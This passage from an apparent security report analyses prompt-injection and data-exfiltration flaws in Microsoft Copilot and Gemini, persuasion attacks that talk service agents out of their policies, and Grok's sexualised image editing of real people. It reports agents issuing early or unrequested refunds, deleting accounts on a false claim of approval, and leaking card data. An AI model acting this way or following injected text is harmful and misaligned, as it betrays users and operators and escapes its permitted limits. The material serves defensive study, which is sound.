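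An application may have more channels for leaking data than its operator realises. Microsoft's list of approved domains failed because at least one service on those domains served content from elsewhere. Reddy and Gujral suggest sending all images through a proxy that accepts only addresses with a valid signature and an expiry date. The operator's code would sign the addresses it had approved, so the proxy would reject an unsigned address made up by the model.

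Reddy and Gujral refer to "our tests" but ran no experiments, so their ratings of eight defences are judgements and need some caution. One rating also conflicts with their text. Their table marks a default of internal sources only as failing to stop the zero-click theft, but the text says EchoLeak "fails by design" if Copilot never uses unknown outside emails to answer questions about internal projects. The claim in the text is more convincing, because an email that never enters the context window can't influence the reply.

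### Three more disclosures about Copilot

In 2026, researchers found new ways to steal data from Copilot. SC Media's *SearchLeak vulnerability allows data theft from Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise* describes one found by the security company Varonis, in which clicking a link gave Copilot a prompt to search the victim's mail or files. While the reply was still arriving, the browser loaded an image whose address contained the results, and Bing's image search passed the request on to the attacker.

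In August 2026, Varonis disclosed CoSnitch, an attack on the consumer version of Copilot. According to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*, the researchers learned how to build the attack from Copilot. Each time it refused a request, it explained why, and they used the explanation in their next attempt. The resulting link ran a prompt as soon as the victim clicked it. The attack could take what the victim had told Copilot, as well as data from Gmail, Google Drive or a calendar if the victim had connected them.

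The EchoLeak team, by then part of Cato Networks, published ReLeak on 3 December 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that the researchers used AI agents to write and test malicious prompts, and found three ways to get data out after an email had reached the mailbox. One went through Copilot's code interpreter, which runs programs in an environment meant to have no outside network access.

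| Flaw | How the attacker's text came in | How the data went out | What the user had to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Email | Image request through Teams | Ask Copilot a work question |
| SearchLeak | Prompt inside a link | Image request through Bing | Click the link |
| CoSnitch | Prompt inside a link | Transfer to the attacker's server | Click the link |
| ReLeak, images | Email | Image request through Bing | Make a normal request |
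| ReLeak, documents | Email | Link in a file that Copilot created, which Microsoft's background software opened | Make a normal request |
| ReLeak, code | Email | Code that contacted the attacker's server | Make a normal request |

In SearchLeak and CoSnitch, the attacker's text arrived as the user's prompt, so excluding outside email from retrieval would not have stopped either attack. The application could instead display any prompt that came from a link and wait for the user to send it. The user might still send it without reading it, but opening the link would no longer run the prompt automatically.

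Microsoft patched all of these flaws. It fixed the code-interpreter route on 17 September, the document route on 11 November and the image route on 15 November. Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* says the researchers had reported them between 29 July and 20 August. The separate dates suggest that Microsoft closed the channels one at a time without fixing their shared cause, Copilot's failure to separate untrusted content from instructions. CoSnitch took longer to patch, about eight months from Varonis's report.

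Cato knew of no customers affected by ReLeak. Its researchers concluded that Microsoft had made "too little progress" since EchoLeak. Cato has an interest in that conclusion because it sells protection against such attacks, but about 18 months after the first disclosure, an email could still start the data theft.

Data can leak through channels other than web requests, as a flaw in Google's Gemini shows. In January 2026, the security company Miggo described an attack that began with instructions in a calendar invitation. When the recipient asked Gemini about her schedule, it wrote a summary of her private meetings into a new calendar event, which the attacker could read under many companies' settings. Google fixed the flaw after Miggo reported it. A filter for links and images would have missed this attack, but requiring the user to approve every new event would have given her a chance to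 stop it.

### Confidential emails and no attacker

Copilot also mishandled private data in early 2026 with no attacker involved. Copilot Chat summarised emails labelled confidential in users' Drafts and Sent Items folders, despite company policies meant to stop Copilot from processing them. ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails* dates the discovery to 21 January and reports that Microsoft blamed an error in its code. Microsoft was rolling out a fix by 10 February.

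Microsoft said that the fault gave nobody access to information they were not already authorised to see. NHS England, whose support site carried a notice about the fault, said that the emails had stayed with their authors and that no patient data had been exposed (BBC, cited in Shrivastava, 2026, *Microsoft Copilot Chat exposes confidential emails of users*).

If those statements are right, the fault was less serious than EchoLeak. It involved private data but no hostile text and no route to an outsider. Copilot took text the user had written from her mailbox into the context window and included it in a reply to her, although the company's rule was that Copilot should not process the email at all. That could still lead to a leak. A manager might ask for a summary of her week, fail to notice that it includes an unsent draft about redundancies, and forward it to her team.

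A defence against prompt injection would not have helped, because there was no injection. Microsoft or a customer could have found the fault by putting a labelled test email in every folder and asking Copilot about them after each update. Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) describes such a test after the fix, with an email about an invented "Project Bunny". Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but couldn't disclose the content because of the label, which still confirmed that the email existed. This does no harm when the user wrote the email, but it could do harm if Copilot revealed the existence of a labelled redundancy plan to a colleague with access to it.

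### What an employee is allowed to see

Microsoft's reassurance depends on how well a company has set its permissions. *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026) discusses a comic video in which an employee asks Copilot for help with her performance goals and learns that she is about to lose her job. The scene is invented, but it could happen without any fault in Copilot. *Microsoft Copilot could expose confidential layoff plans to employees* (People Matters) explains that old sharing settings, public links and overly broad groups can give employees access to files that nobody meant them to read.

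Michael Bargury of the security firm Zenity told Fortune that he had seen many cases of AI agents revealing important information to employees who should not have had access to it. He argues that companies built their permission systems for humans and relied on the effort of searching to deter curious employees. An AI assistant can search thousands of badly protected files in response to one innocent question.

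Bargury compares restricting individual files to Whac-a-Mole and recommends detecting leaks and reacting quickly, a market in which his firm works. An alert can't keep a redundancy plan secret once an employee has read it. Monitoring is more useful for finding the next badly protected folder. Before turning the assistant on, a company can start by restricting access to the files that would do the most damage if leaked, such as those on salaries and legal disputes.

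### Checking permissions before the model runs

The application should check an employee's permissions when it retrieves a passage, so that restricted text never enters the context window. Once the text is there, an instruction to withhold it from certain employees is about as unreliable as an instruction to keep a system prompt secret, and a filter on the finished reply would have to recognise the restricted content even when the model has paraphrased it.

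The search software usually needs access to every file to index them. Letting the assistant search with those same rights is a serious mistake, because every employee then gets them too. The server should take the user's identity from her login and pass it to the search, which should return only what she may read.

Suppose an employee asks about plans for the Leeds office, and three of the five best-matching passages come from a restructuring file that she can't open. If code removes those three after the search, the model has only two passages and may give a poor answer. If the search excludes the file from the start, three permitted passages can take their places. Both methods keep the file out of the context window, but the second gives a better answer.

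The check also has to use current permissions. Some systems copy access rights into the index when they process a file. If the copy updates only at night, someone who leaves the personnel department in the morning can still get its files through the assistant for the rest of the day.

Even a perfect version of this check would not have stopped EchoLeak, because the employee was entitled to read both her private files and the email. The check tests her right to each passage separately, but EchoLeak exploited the combination of a private file with text from an outsider. So the operator also has to either keep the two apart, as Reddy and Gujral propose, or restrict what can happen when both are present, with a design such as CaMeL, which tracks where data came from and limits where it can go.

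### Copies that escape the check

Data can also reach the wrong person through a copy made after the original check. For example, some applications add a summary of a whole folder to a shared index so that the search can match broad questions. If one of ten files in the folder is restricted, the summary may reveal its main points to everyone with access to the folder. The safer options are to show the summary only to people who can open all ten files, or to write it without the restricted one.

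A cache stores an answer so that the application doesn't have to produce it again. Suppose a director asks about the Leeds office and gets an answer based on the restructuring file, and a junior employee later asks the same question. If the cache matches answers by the wording of the question alone, she gets the director's answer, and the permission check never runs because no retrieval takes place. The operator can prevent this by keeping a separate cache for each user, though the application will then reuse fewer answers.

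An assistant's memory, the notes it keeps between conversations, can retain information after a user has lost access to the source, and it can also retain an attacker's instructions. In another part of CoSnitch, a web page contained hidden instructions that Copilot saved to the victim's Copilot memory when she asked for a summary. The instructions remained after password changes and on new devices. According to the United Nations University (UNU), the only reliable way to remove them was to review and reset the memory settings by hand.

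Such an attack makes Willison's conditions harder to test, because they no longer have to occur in the same conversation. The assistant can read an untrusted page days before it reads the private data. An operator that separates outside content from internal files within each chat would also need to separate them in the assistant's memory, or stop the assistant from saving anything while it reads outside content.

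Logs are a simpler problem. A member of the kettle shop's support staff who has no access to the order database may still find customers' addresses in the log. The shop could log a reference to each order instead of the details, so that anyone who needed them would have to go through the database and its permission check. The logged reply might still contain an address, so the log would also need its own access rules.

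## Workflow bypass: service agents talked out of their own rules

A service agent is an assistant that uses tools to carry out customers' requests. To attack one, a dishonest customer may need only a plausible story typed into the chat, whereas the attacks on Copilot needed a planted email or a crafted link. If the story works, the agent skips a required step and the customer gets something the operator's rules forbid.

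### A refund in four steps

The kettle shop has a procedure for damaged goods:

1. Look up the order and confirm that it belongs to the logged-in customer.
2. Get a photo of the damage.
3. Offer a replacement, and continue only if the customer declines it.
4. Pay the refund.

In one version of the assistant, these steps are four sentences in the system prompt. The model can call the refund tool at any time, so the steps happen in order only if the model follows the prompt. In the other version, the server keeps a record of each claim, and the refund tool checks it before paying. If the photo is missing, the tool returns an error that names the missing step, and the model can then ask for the photo.

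| What the customer does | Order stated in the prompt | Order enforced by the server |
|---|---|---|
| Claims that staff have already seen the photo | The model may skip step 2, and the tool pays | The tool refuses, because the record has no photo |
| Demands money before hearing about a replacement | The model may skip step 3, and the tool pays | The tool refuses |
| Gives another customer's order number | The model may accept it | The lookup returns only her own orders |
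| Sends a photo of somebody else's broken kettle | The tool pays | The tool pays |

The server's check also depends on who writes the record. If the model calls another tool to mark the replacement as declined, a persuasive customer can get it to make that call too, and the refund tool then finds a complete record. It would be safer if the upload service recorded the photo and the customer declined the replacement by pressing a button.

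*Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Stettler, Girardet and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar comparison. A scripted customer complained about a service outage and asked for a refund. The agent could look up the policy, which required it to open a ticket, offer an extension and then offer a credit before giving a refund. Six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each did the task five times in each set-up.

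| Set-up | Refund paid too early | Whole task done correctly |
|---|---|---|
| All tools available | 9 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| A coordinator and specialist agents | 18 of 30 | 9 of 30 |
| Tools grouped by role | 5 of 30 | 25 of 30 |
| All tools available, plus a check on the order of steps | 0 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| Tools grouped by role, plus the same check | 0 of 30 | 24 of 30 |

The zeros follow from the design, since the check blocks every early refund. Without the check, agents issued refunds too early in up to 60% of runs, although the customer used no elaborate deception. With all tools available, the check blocked a refund in eight runs. In six of those, the agent went back and finished the process properly, apparently because the error message served as a reminder.

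Stettler and his co-authors work for Skilder, which makes the role-based system, and they tested a simulation of it. The plain check without the roles gave the best result, which makes their comparison more believable.

In a second test, a user asked for a $1,200 refund, which the agent should have passed to a person without paying anything. With all tools available and no limit in code, the agent paid a refund in 54 of 60 runs. With a $500 limit in code, it never paid more than $500, but in nine runs it paid exactly $500, which nobody had asked for. The limit capped the loss but did not enforce the rule about passing the request to a person. To enforce that rule, the refund tool would also have to check for a recorded approval.

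### A dishonest customer who has read the policy

In *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents*, Nakash, Kour and colleagues (2025) simulated a customer who lies, whereas Stettler's refund customer was impatient but honest. They started from τ-bench, a public set of simulated customer-service tasks in which an agent has tools, a database and a written policy.

The airline cases came from running each of the 50 tasks with an agent that had no policy and comparing its actions with the permitted ones. A manual check of the differences left 20 tasks in which the customer wanted something forbidden, such as cancelling a ticket that didn't qualify. For the retailer, a new rule required the agent to authenticate a customer before any sensitive action, and a new tool let it do so. This gave 30 more cases. An attack succeeded only if the agent carried out the forbidden action, so merely confusing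 the agent did not count.

Four components play the dishonest customer. One reads the policy and picks out the rules that stand in the way. Another invents a situation in which those rules would allow the request, and a third lists true facts that the customer should avoid mentioning. The last one holds the conversation, for up to 30 turns. These are the results for the airline cases, with GPT-4o as both agent and customer:

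| Simulated customer | Success in one try | At least one success in four tries |
|---|---|---|
| Policy-aware liar | 70.0% | 85.0% |
| Emotional pressure | 50.0% | 65.0% |
| Direct prompt injection | 47.5% | 70.0% |
| Repeated insistence | 47.5% | 65.0% |
| No strategy | 42.5% | 60.0% |
| A well-known jailbreak prompt | 35.0% | 50.0% |

Each rate in the middle column comes from 80 conversations, so the gap between 50.0% and 47.5% is two conversations. The jailbreak did no better than asking plainly, and may have done worse. An operator that tested its agent only with jailbreaks would have measured half the success rate that lying achieved. The plain request worked 42.5% of the time, so many of the failures required no persuasion.

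The attack's success depended mostly on the invented situation. Removing the component that planned it lowered the success rate from 70.0% to 46.6%, while removing the one that advised on what to leave out lowered it only to 67.5%.

The retail results were much better. GPT-4o let through 2.5% of single attacks, and Qwen2.5-70B, the weakest of the five models tested, let through 31.7%. Nakash and colleagues rightly treat this as evidence that agents fail even at simple rules, but GPT-4o's low rate deserves as much attention. The retail agent had a tool for checking identity, so it didn't have to rely on the customer's account.

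This difference also limits what code can check. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a program that checks every tool call against a customer-service policy. For its retail rules, the program reads the state of the order from the database, but for some of its airline rules it has to take the reason for a cancellation from the conversation. Code can catch a customer who lies about having insurance by looking up the booking, but if she lies about being ill, it can establish only that she said so, and the airline would need a doctor's note.

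Nakash and colleagues tried three defences, all of them changes to the prompt:

- marking the policy as more important than anything the user writes;
- repeating the whole policy before every reply;
- repeating only the parts relevant to the request.

The last defence worked best, and the first was inadequate. All three lost most of their effectiveness when the policy-aware liar tried repeatedly. Even with the best defence, the attacker's average success rate across the five models exceeded 80% by the fourth try. Without any defence, the average was 88%, calculated from the airline results.

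The simulated liar knew the full policy. This is realistic for an airline that publishes its conditions, but less so for a shop that keeps its refund rules private. The five models are also old now, and 20 airline cases is a small sample.

### 1.8 million attempts on 22 agents

In March and April 2025, the security company Gray Swan ran a public competition to attack AI agents, sponsored by the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 simulated deployments. More than 60,000 attempts, or about 3.3%, led to a policy violation. Attacks succeeded against every model and for every behaviour the organisers had targeted.

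A real operator should never leave some of these rules to a model. In one scenario, a medical clerk's system prompt contained a rule against looking up anyone except the current user, but the lookup tool accepted any user's number. In another, an agent sold insulin under a legal maximum of $35 a vial, and participants had to get it to sell at least 1,250 vials for $350 or more each. The server could take the user's number from the login and reject any price above $35. The organisers reasonably left these checks out because they were testing models, so the 3.3% applies to agents without them.

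Attacks succeeded in 12.7% of sessions, which was higher than the success rate per attempt. The per-session rate was 5.7% when participants attacked through the chat and 27.1% when they hid instructions in material that the agent read. For forbidden actions, the rates were 4.2% and 36.8%. Customers who attack through the chat are therefore less likely to succeed, but every service agent is exposed to them.

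The organisers selected 4,700 successful attacks and replayed them against 19 models, some of which had not taken part. One attack per behaviour broke a model's rules in 20% to 60% of behaviours. With ten attacks per behaviour, most models came close to 100%, so an attacker can reuse attacks that worked on other models.

More capable models tended to resist attacks better, but the tendency was weak and had large exceptions. Capability was measured with a test of graduate-level science questions. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini had similar capability but very different robustness, and GPT-4.5, though much larger than GPT-4o, was not correspondingly more robust.

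*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results from a second competition, in which 8,648 of 271,588 attempts against 13 models succeeded, all through text planted in outside material. The correlation between capability and attack success was −0.31, which could easily be chance with only 13 models (p = 0.3). The developer mattered more. Success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and all three Claude models were at or below 1.3%. For an operator choosing a model, results under attack are a better guide to its resistance than general ability.

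### Newer models

Models have improved considerably since then. The figures below come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the Japanese news site TechFeed, and the blogger cozypet, who quotes Anthropic's system card. All the tests involve Gray Swan, but their attacks differ, so only rows from the same test can be compared.

| Model | Test | One attempt | Repeated attempts |
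|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Strong attacks | 4.7% | 63% after 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Attacks from the 2025 competition | | 15.9% after 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacks from the 2025 competition | | 6.0% after 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Attacks from the 2025 competition | | 9.6% after 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2026 test with planted text | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2026 test with planted text | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 |

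Opus 4.8 did worse than the model it replaced, so operators should repeat their tests after every upgrade. According to TechFeed, Anthropic dropped the older test because its models had nearly saturated it. Gray Swan has kept running rounds of its competition, most recently in August 2026 according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

OpenAI's figures also show a higher failure rate for indirect attacks than for direct ones. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks written by the company's attacking model and on 3.77% of indirect ones, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026).

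The best result depended on safeguards outside the model. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attacks succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, but only in products with two added safeguards, one of which blocks dangerous actions before they run. Without them, the attack success rate was 3.7%.

These improvements may not help against the dishonest airline customer. An honest customer might also type "I bought insurance", and training a model to ignore planted instructions need not make it doubt such a claim. Stettler and colleagues included one such test, in which a user made a normal support request and then asked the agent to delete some accounts, claiming that a manager had verbally approved it. With all tools available, the agent carried out a destructive action in 23 of 60 runs. The six models included some small and cheap ones,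 so the best presumably did better than this average.

### How attempts add up

If an attack succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If n attempts are independent, all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 3.3%, the average in the 2025 competition, ten attempts give 29%, 21 attempts give an even chance (51%), and 100 give 97%. Setting P to one half and solving for n shows how many attempts an attacker needs for an even chance at other rates:

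| Success rate per attempt | Attempts for an even chance |
|---|---|
| 8.5% | 8 |
| 3.3% | 21 |
| 0.5% | 139 |
| 0.05% | 1,386 |

The formula is only a rough guide, because 3.3% is an average over many models, scenarios and attackers, and an individual agent's rate may differ. If 6.6% of attempts succeeded against half of all agents and none succeeded against the other half, the average would still be 3.3%. Making 21 attempts on each agent would then succeed at least once against 76% of the vulnerable half, which is 38% of all agents, instead of the 51% the formula gives. More attempts could not raise the overall figure above 50%.

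The policy-aware liar succeeded on 70% of single tries. If tries were independent, the chance of at least one success in four would be 99%, but the measured rate was 85% because some airline cases were harder than others. For Claude Opus 4.5, a 4.7% success rate per attempt would give 99% after 100 independent attempts, but the measured rate was 63%.

Attempts also affect each other. An attacker who learns from each refusal does better than the formula predicts, and one who keeps repeating a failed approach does worse. In the competition with planted text, the success rate against several models rose after about 4,000 to 9,000 attempts, possibly because someone had found a method others could reuse. An operator can lower an attacker's chances by locking an account after several refused refunds.

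For the shop, n is the total number of attempts by all its customers. If 200 dishonest claims arrive in a month and each has a 0.5% chance of succeeding, the shop should expect one success (200 × 0.005). That is tolerable if the refund tool can't pay more than the price of a kettle, but could be ruinous if the tool accepts any amount.

### A free trip from a booking agent

*Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025), by the security company Tenable, describes a demonstration agent that could disclose more data than it should. The researchers built it in Copilot Studio, which lets employees create agents without writing code. It acted as a travel agent that took bookings, sent summaries and changed reservations. They filled its database with invented customers and card numbers. According to Ynetnews' *Free flights, leaking credit card data*, they also instructed it to verify a customer's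 identity before it disclosed or changed anything.

The agent first refused to describe its tools, then listed them when the researchers reworded the question as an instruction. Next they asked for several reservations by number and received other customers' card details. The researchers had given the agent an action that fetches one reservation at a time, expecting this to limit what anyone could see, but the agent ran it once for each number.

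Finally, they asked the agent to change the price of a trip from $1,000 to $0, and it did. Customers needed the update action to change their dates or the number of guests, but the action could write to every field in the reservation, including the price.

The customer's text crossed the boundary between the chat and the agent. The model could access every reservation and every field in it. The attack exposed card numbers in a reply and put a false price in the database. A lookup limited to the logged-in customer's bookings would have prevented the leak, and an update tool that accepted only dates and guest numbers would have prevented the price change, however the customer phrased the request.

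Tenable, which sells security products for AI systems, attacked an agent it had designed itself, so the demonstration doesn't show how many real agents have the same faults. A price of zero in the database also doesn't necessarily mean a free holiday, because a real travel company might recalculate the price before taking payment. But the faults were easy to introduce. Someone who wants customers to be able to change their dates could choose a general update action without thinking about the price.

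### Functions, permissions and autonomy

OWASP's category of excessive agency covers three faults, and Tenable's agent had all of them.

Excessive functionality means the agent has tools, or options within a tool, that its job doesn't require. The booking agent only needed to change dates, but it had a tool that could edit anything.

Permissions are excessive when the account behind a tool has wider rights than the task needs. The booking agent's connection could read all customers' reservations, although each conversation concerned only one customer. The reservation store also did not need to contain card numbers.

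Excessive autonomy is the power to take consequential actions without anyone's confirmation. Nobody had to approve a price cut of $1,000.

The first two faults overlap, since the operator could protect the price either by limiting what the tool can do or by removing write access to that field. Doing both is sensible, because a later change may undo one of them. Tenable recommends splitting a data store if it doesn't allow separate permissions for each field.

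Removing a tool is the most dependable of these remedies. In the test with the false claim of a manager's approval, Stettler and colleagues also did 60 runs in which a support agent could not obtain the administrator's tools, and no destructive action was carried out in any of them. When the system had specialist agents that included an administrator, the agents usually refused, but three runs still ended in a destructive action.

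A model's good behaviour can hide a fault in the application. In another test, a user asked in professional language for a fraud investigation that included two forbidden steps, contacting the suspect and exporting personal data. Claude Opus 4.7 passed all ten runs with every tool available, but the six models tested passed only 12 of 60 runs in total. An operator that had tested only Opus might have left the export tool in place and later switched to a cheaper model.

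### What a hard-coded check costs

Moving a rule into code makes it somewhat less flexible. The kettle shop's server requires a photo, but a blind customer may not be able to take one, and a customer whose kettle caught fire may have thrown it away. A member of staff would pay both. A model that had the procedure only in its prompt might too, but the liar exploits that same flexibility. The shop can give the agent a tool that passes the case to a person, so that a refusal by the server doesn't end the conversation.

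Strict checks don't seem to make ordinary service much worse. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* reports that agents completed about as many tasks with its checks as without them, and that average running time changed by less than 7%. *Beyond IVR* (Balaji, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that had a whole procedure in one fixed prompt with agents whose surrounding program controlled the procedure. Over 703 simulated conversations, the program-controlled agents followed policy much better, and with this design GPT-4o-mini beat the larger GPT-4o. The researchers work for a company that sells customer-service software, and the simulated customers were probably easier to handle than real ones.

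Writing the check is harder. A policy written for people contains words such as "reasonable" and "damaged", and somebody has to decide what they mean in code. *PolicyGuard* (2026) points out that code derived from a policy can run without errors and still leave out part of the policy. Its method uses a second model to read the conversation and judge each tool call before it runs. This handles vague rules better, but the second model can also make mistakes, and it reads the same false story as the first. The shop could combine the two methods by leaving "damaged" to a model and using code to check the amount, the ownership of the order and the 30-day limit against its database.

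### Human approval

For large or irreversible actions, the operator can require a person to approve the tool call before it runs. An employee may notice something no rule anticipated, such as a customer who has claimed for three cracked kettles this year. But if the shop pays 400 refunds a day and each review takes 30 seconds, the reviews take more than three hours a day. Reviewers who approve almost every request tend to stop reading them. This approval fatigue can remove most of the protection, even though refunds are still delayed by the review.

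Staff are more likely to check refund requests carefully when there are fewer of them. If they review only refunds over £100, and those make up 5% of 400 requests, they have 20 to review, which takes ten minutes. To catch claims kept just under the limit, the shop should also review a random sample of smaller refunds and have code count the claims on each account.

The reviewer can also be misled if the approval screen shows the model's own summary, which could repeat the customer's false story. In the competition with planted text, most attacks counted only if the agent's final reply gave no sign that anything had gone wrong, and 8,648 attempts met the organisers' criteria. Dziemian and colleagues note that the full record of an agent's tool calls is usually too long and complicated for a person to inspect. The screen should therefore take the amount, the original price, the photo and the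 earlier claims straight from the shop's systems.

The approval has to reach the refund tool as a record that a member of staff created after logging in. If the tool relies on the model's output to confirm that a manager agreed, a customer can fake the approval by telling the model that one did.

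## Over-compliance: Grok's image editing and false medical requests

The simulated airline customer had to lie to the agent, sometimes over many turns. Over-compliance takes no lies and no persistence, because the application simply does what the user asks. It covers two different failures. In the first, a user openly makes a harmful request and the application grants it, as when the kettle shop refunds a two-year-old kettle. In the second, the request contains a false premise, and the model accepts it in order to be helpful. A customer might ask for a note telling her flatmates that a steel kettle is safe to switch on empty, and the assistant writes a friendly one. (A hallucination differs from this second failure in that nobody asked for the false statement.)

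The two failures need different remedies. Refusing the refund requires a rule about what the application may do, while refusing the note requires a fact about kettles, which the model may already have learned in training.

The model's behaviour determines whether a single request succeeds, but the amount of harm that follows depends largely on who the application lets make requests, whose data they can include, and who sees the result.

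### Image editing in public replies

Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company xAI, now called SpaceXAI, and it is built into his social network, X. In late December 2025 and early January 2026, X users could have Grok alter photographs of real people, and many used it to make sexualised images of women and children. A typical request took this path:

1. A user replied to a public post that contained a photograph, mentioned Grok's account and typed a short instruction.
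2. X passed the instruction and the photograph to the model. The person in the photograph had no part in the exchange.
3. The model edited the photograph.
4. Grok's account published the result as a reply, where the person's own followers could see it.

An ordinary user wrote the request and stated exactly what he wanted. The more important boundary crossing was the photograph's move from its subject's post into an editing tool controlled by a stranger. No step established whether she had consented. The model had access to an image editor and a public account, and it caused the harm by posting the edited image from that account within moments of the request.

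X could have put several controls outside the model. It could have let people edit only photographs they had uploaded, though a user can save a stranger's photograph and upload it. It could also have run each result through an image classifier before publication, or shown it only to the person who asked. Showing results privately would have removed the audience and probably much of the appeal. It would not have been enough for sexual images of children, which are abuse material even if only one person sees them, so those have to be stopped before or during generation.

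According to internal documents cited in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026), Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. By an outside estimate, Grok had 83.5 million monthly users in the last quarter of that year.

### How many images

Three groups published estimates in January 2026. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, drew a random sample for *Grok floods X with sexualized images*. The New York Times counted the images Grok's account had posted and estimated what share was sexualised. AI Forensics, a European non-profit, examined an earlier week.

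| Source | Period | Basis | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | 20,000 images sampled from 4.6 million | About 3 million sexualised images, about 23,000 of them appearing to show children |
| The New York Times | Nine days, to 8 January | 4.4 million posted images | At least 1.8 million sexualised images of women |
| AI Forensics | 25 December to 1 January | About 20,000 images | 53% showed people in minimal clothing; 2% showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger |

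CCDH classed 12,995 of the 20,000 sampled images as sexualised (65%) and 101 as sexualised images of children (0.5%), then applied those shares to the total. A count of 101 has a sampling error of roughly 20% either way, which gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000 sexualised images of children. This range does not include classification error, which arises because a person or program has to judge the apparent age of someone in an altered picture.

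CCDH did not look at the users' requests, so its 3 million images may include pictures of invented people and of people who had agreed. Vergnolle writes that "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse were generated and spread. This overstates the evidence, since the figure is a central estimate and nobody has tested each image against a legal definition. AI Forensics' 2% is compatible with CCDH's 0.5%, because the 2% covers a different week and counts everyone who looked 18 or younger, whether or not the image was sexualised.

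Even the lowest estimate is very large. On CCDH's total, Grok produced about 290 images a minute for 11 days, and a team of three could not have looked at them all. The volume was this high because of the application. Comparable editing tools already existed on specialised websites, but users had to find one, upload a photograph and publish the result themselves, and X had removed all of that work.

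### One restriction after another

X's first public response was a warning to its users. At the start of January, its safety account said that anyone who got Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, a statement X also gave to the BBC, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). Suspending an account may deter other users, but it happens after the image is already public.

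On 9 January X began allowing only paying subscribers to request images in public replies. This reduced the number of people who could ask and made them easier to identify, but subscribers could still make the same images, and other routes to the image tool stayed open. On 14 January X announced that Grok's account would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing for any user, including subscribers.

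xAI also restricted the separate Grok app and website, blocking images of real people in revealing clothing, according to Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator. Reuters reporters then tested the new limits by asking the Grok chatbot to alter photographs of themselves and colleagues. Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 requests in mid-January and 29 of 43 at the end of the month. Chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Meta declined. According to The News' *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content*, Grok complied even when the reporters said the subjects had not consented.

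The test was small, and the reporters were looking for failures. Still, the rate fell only from 82% to 67%, even though the model had been given the decisive fact. The rivals' refusals show that a developer could already have prevented most of this. X had closed the public channel first, which reduced the spread of the images more than it changed the model's behaviour.

Later restrictions dealt mainly with children's access to pornography. SpaceXAI blocked people with UK IP addresses from viewing, making or sharing pornographic images with the standalone Grok, and stopped its companion chatbots from having sexually explicit conversations with UK users. Because the image block depends on the user's apparent location, it protects a victim in the UK only from users who also appear to be there.

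### The regulators in December 2026

Ofcom opened an investigation of X in January 2026. It has since collected evidence on how X assessed the risk of illegal content, how easily users could report it, and how X decided on their reports. During the inquiry Ofcom found that some accounts without an age check could see pornography on X. X changed its systems, and Ofcom dropped that part of the investigation. In October Ofcom said it would now decide whether X had broken the law. It had not issued a provisional view. If it does, X will have the right to respond before any final decision. The maximum fine is 10% of worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater.

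Ofcom could not investigate image creation in the standalone Grok service, because the Online Safety Act only partly covers chatbots. It could therefore investigate only one of the two products in which the same model could make the same image.

The European Commission is investigating X under the Digital Services Act (DSA), which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their own services. It had not reached a decision by 3 December. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok as a risk. In one of them, X rated the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". She argues that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, so X had to include it. X made a common threat modelling mistake by assessing the social network but leaving out a process that could publish to it.

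The DSA allows fines of up to 6% of global turnover. Infokava's *EU accuses Meta of failing to protect Facebook and Instagram users* reports only two fines so far, including one of €120 million against X in December 2025 for other breaches.

### The EU ban

Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act, as amended by the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), has also banned some systems that make such images. One clause covers realistic material that shows an identifiable person's intimate parts, or the person in sexually explicit activity, without explicit consent. A second covers child sexual abuse material.

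The regulation treats providers, who put a system on the market, differently from deployers, who use it. A provider breaks the ban if making such material is the system's purpose. A general image editor can also break it, if two conditions are both met:

- The system's design or features make such output reasonably foreseeable and reproducible, without significant technical modification by the user.
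- The system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent the output reliably and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

A deployer breaks the ban only if it uses a system in order to make the material. The AI Act doesn't count private, non-professional users as deployers, so the person who typed a request to Grok would usually be subject to criminal law instead.

After January 2026, providers of photo editors could not easily claim that this misuse was unforeseeable, so most disputes will probably be about whether the safeguards were adequate. The regulation requires measures that match the state of the art and demonstrably reduce the likelihood of the output, so a rival's refusal of the same request would be useful evidence.

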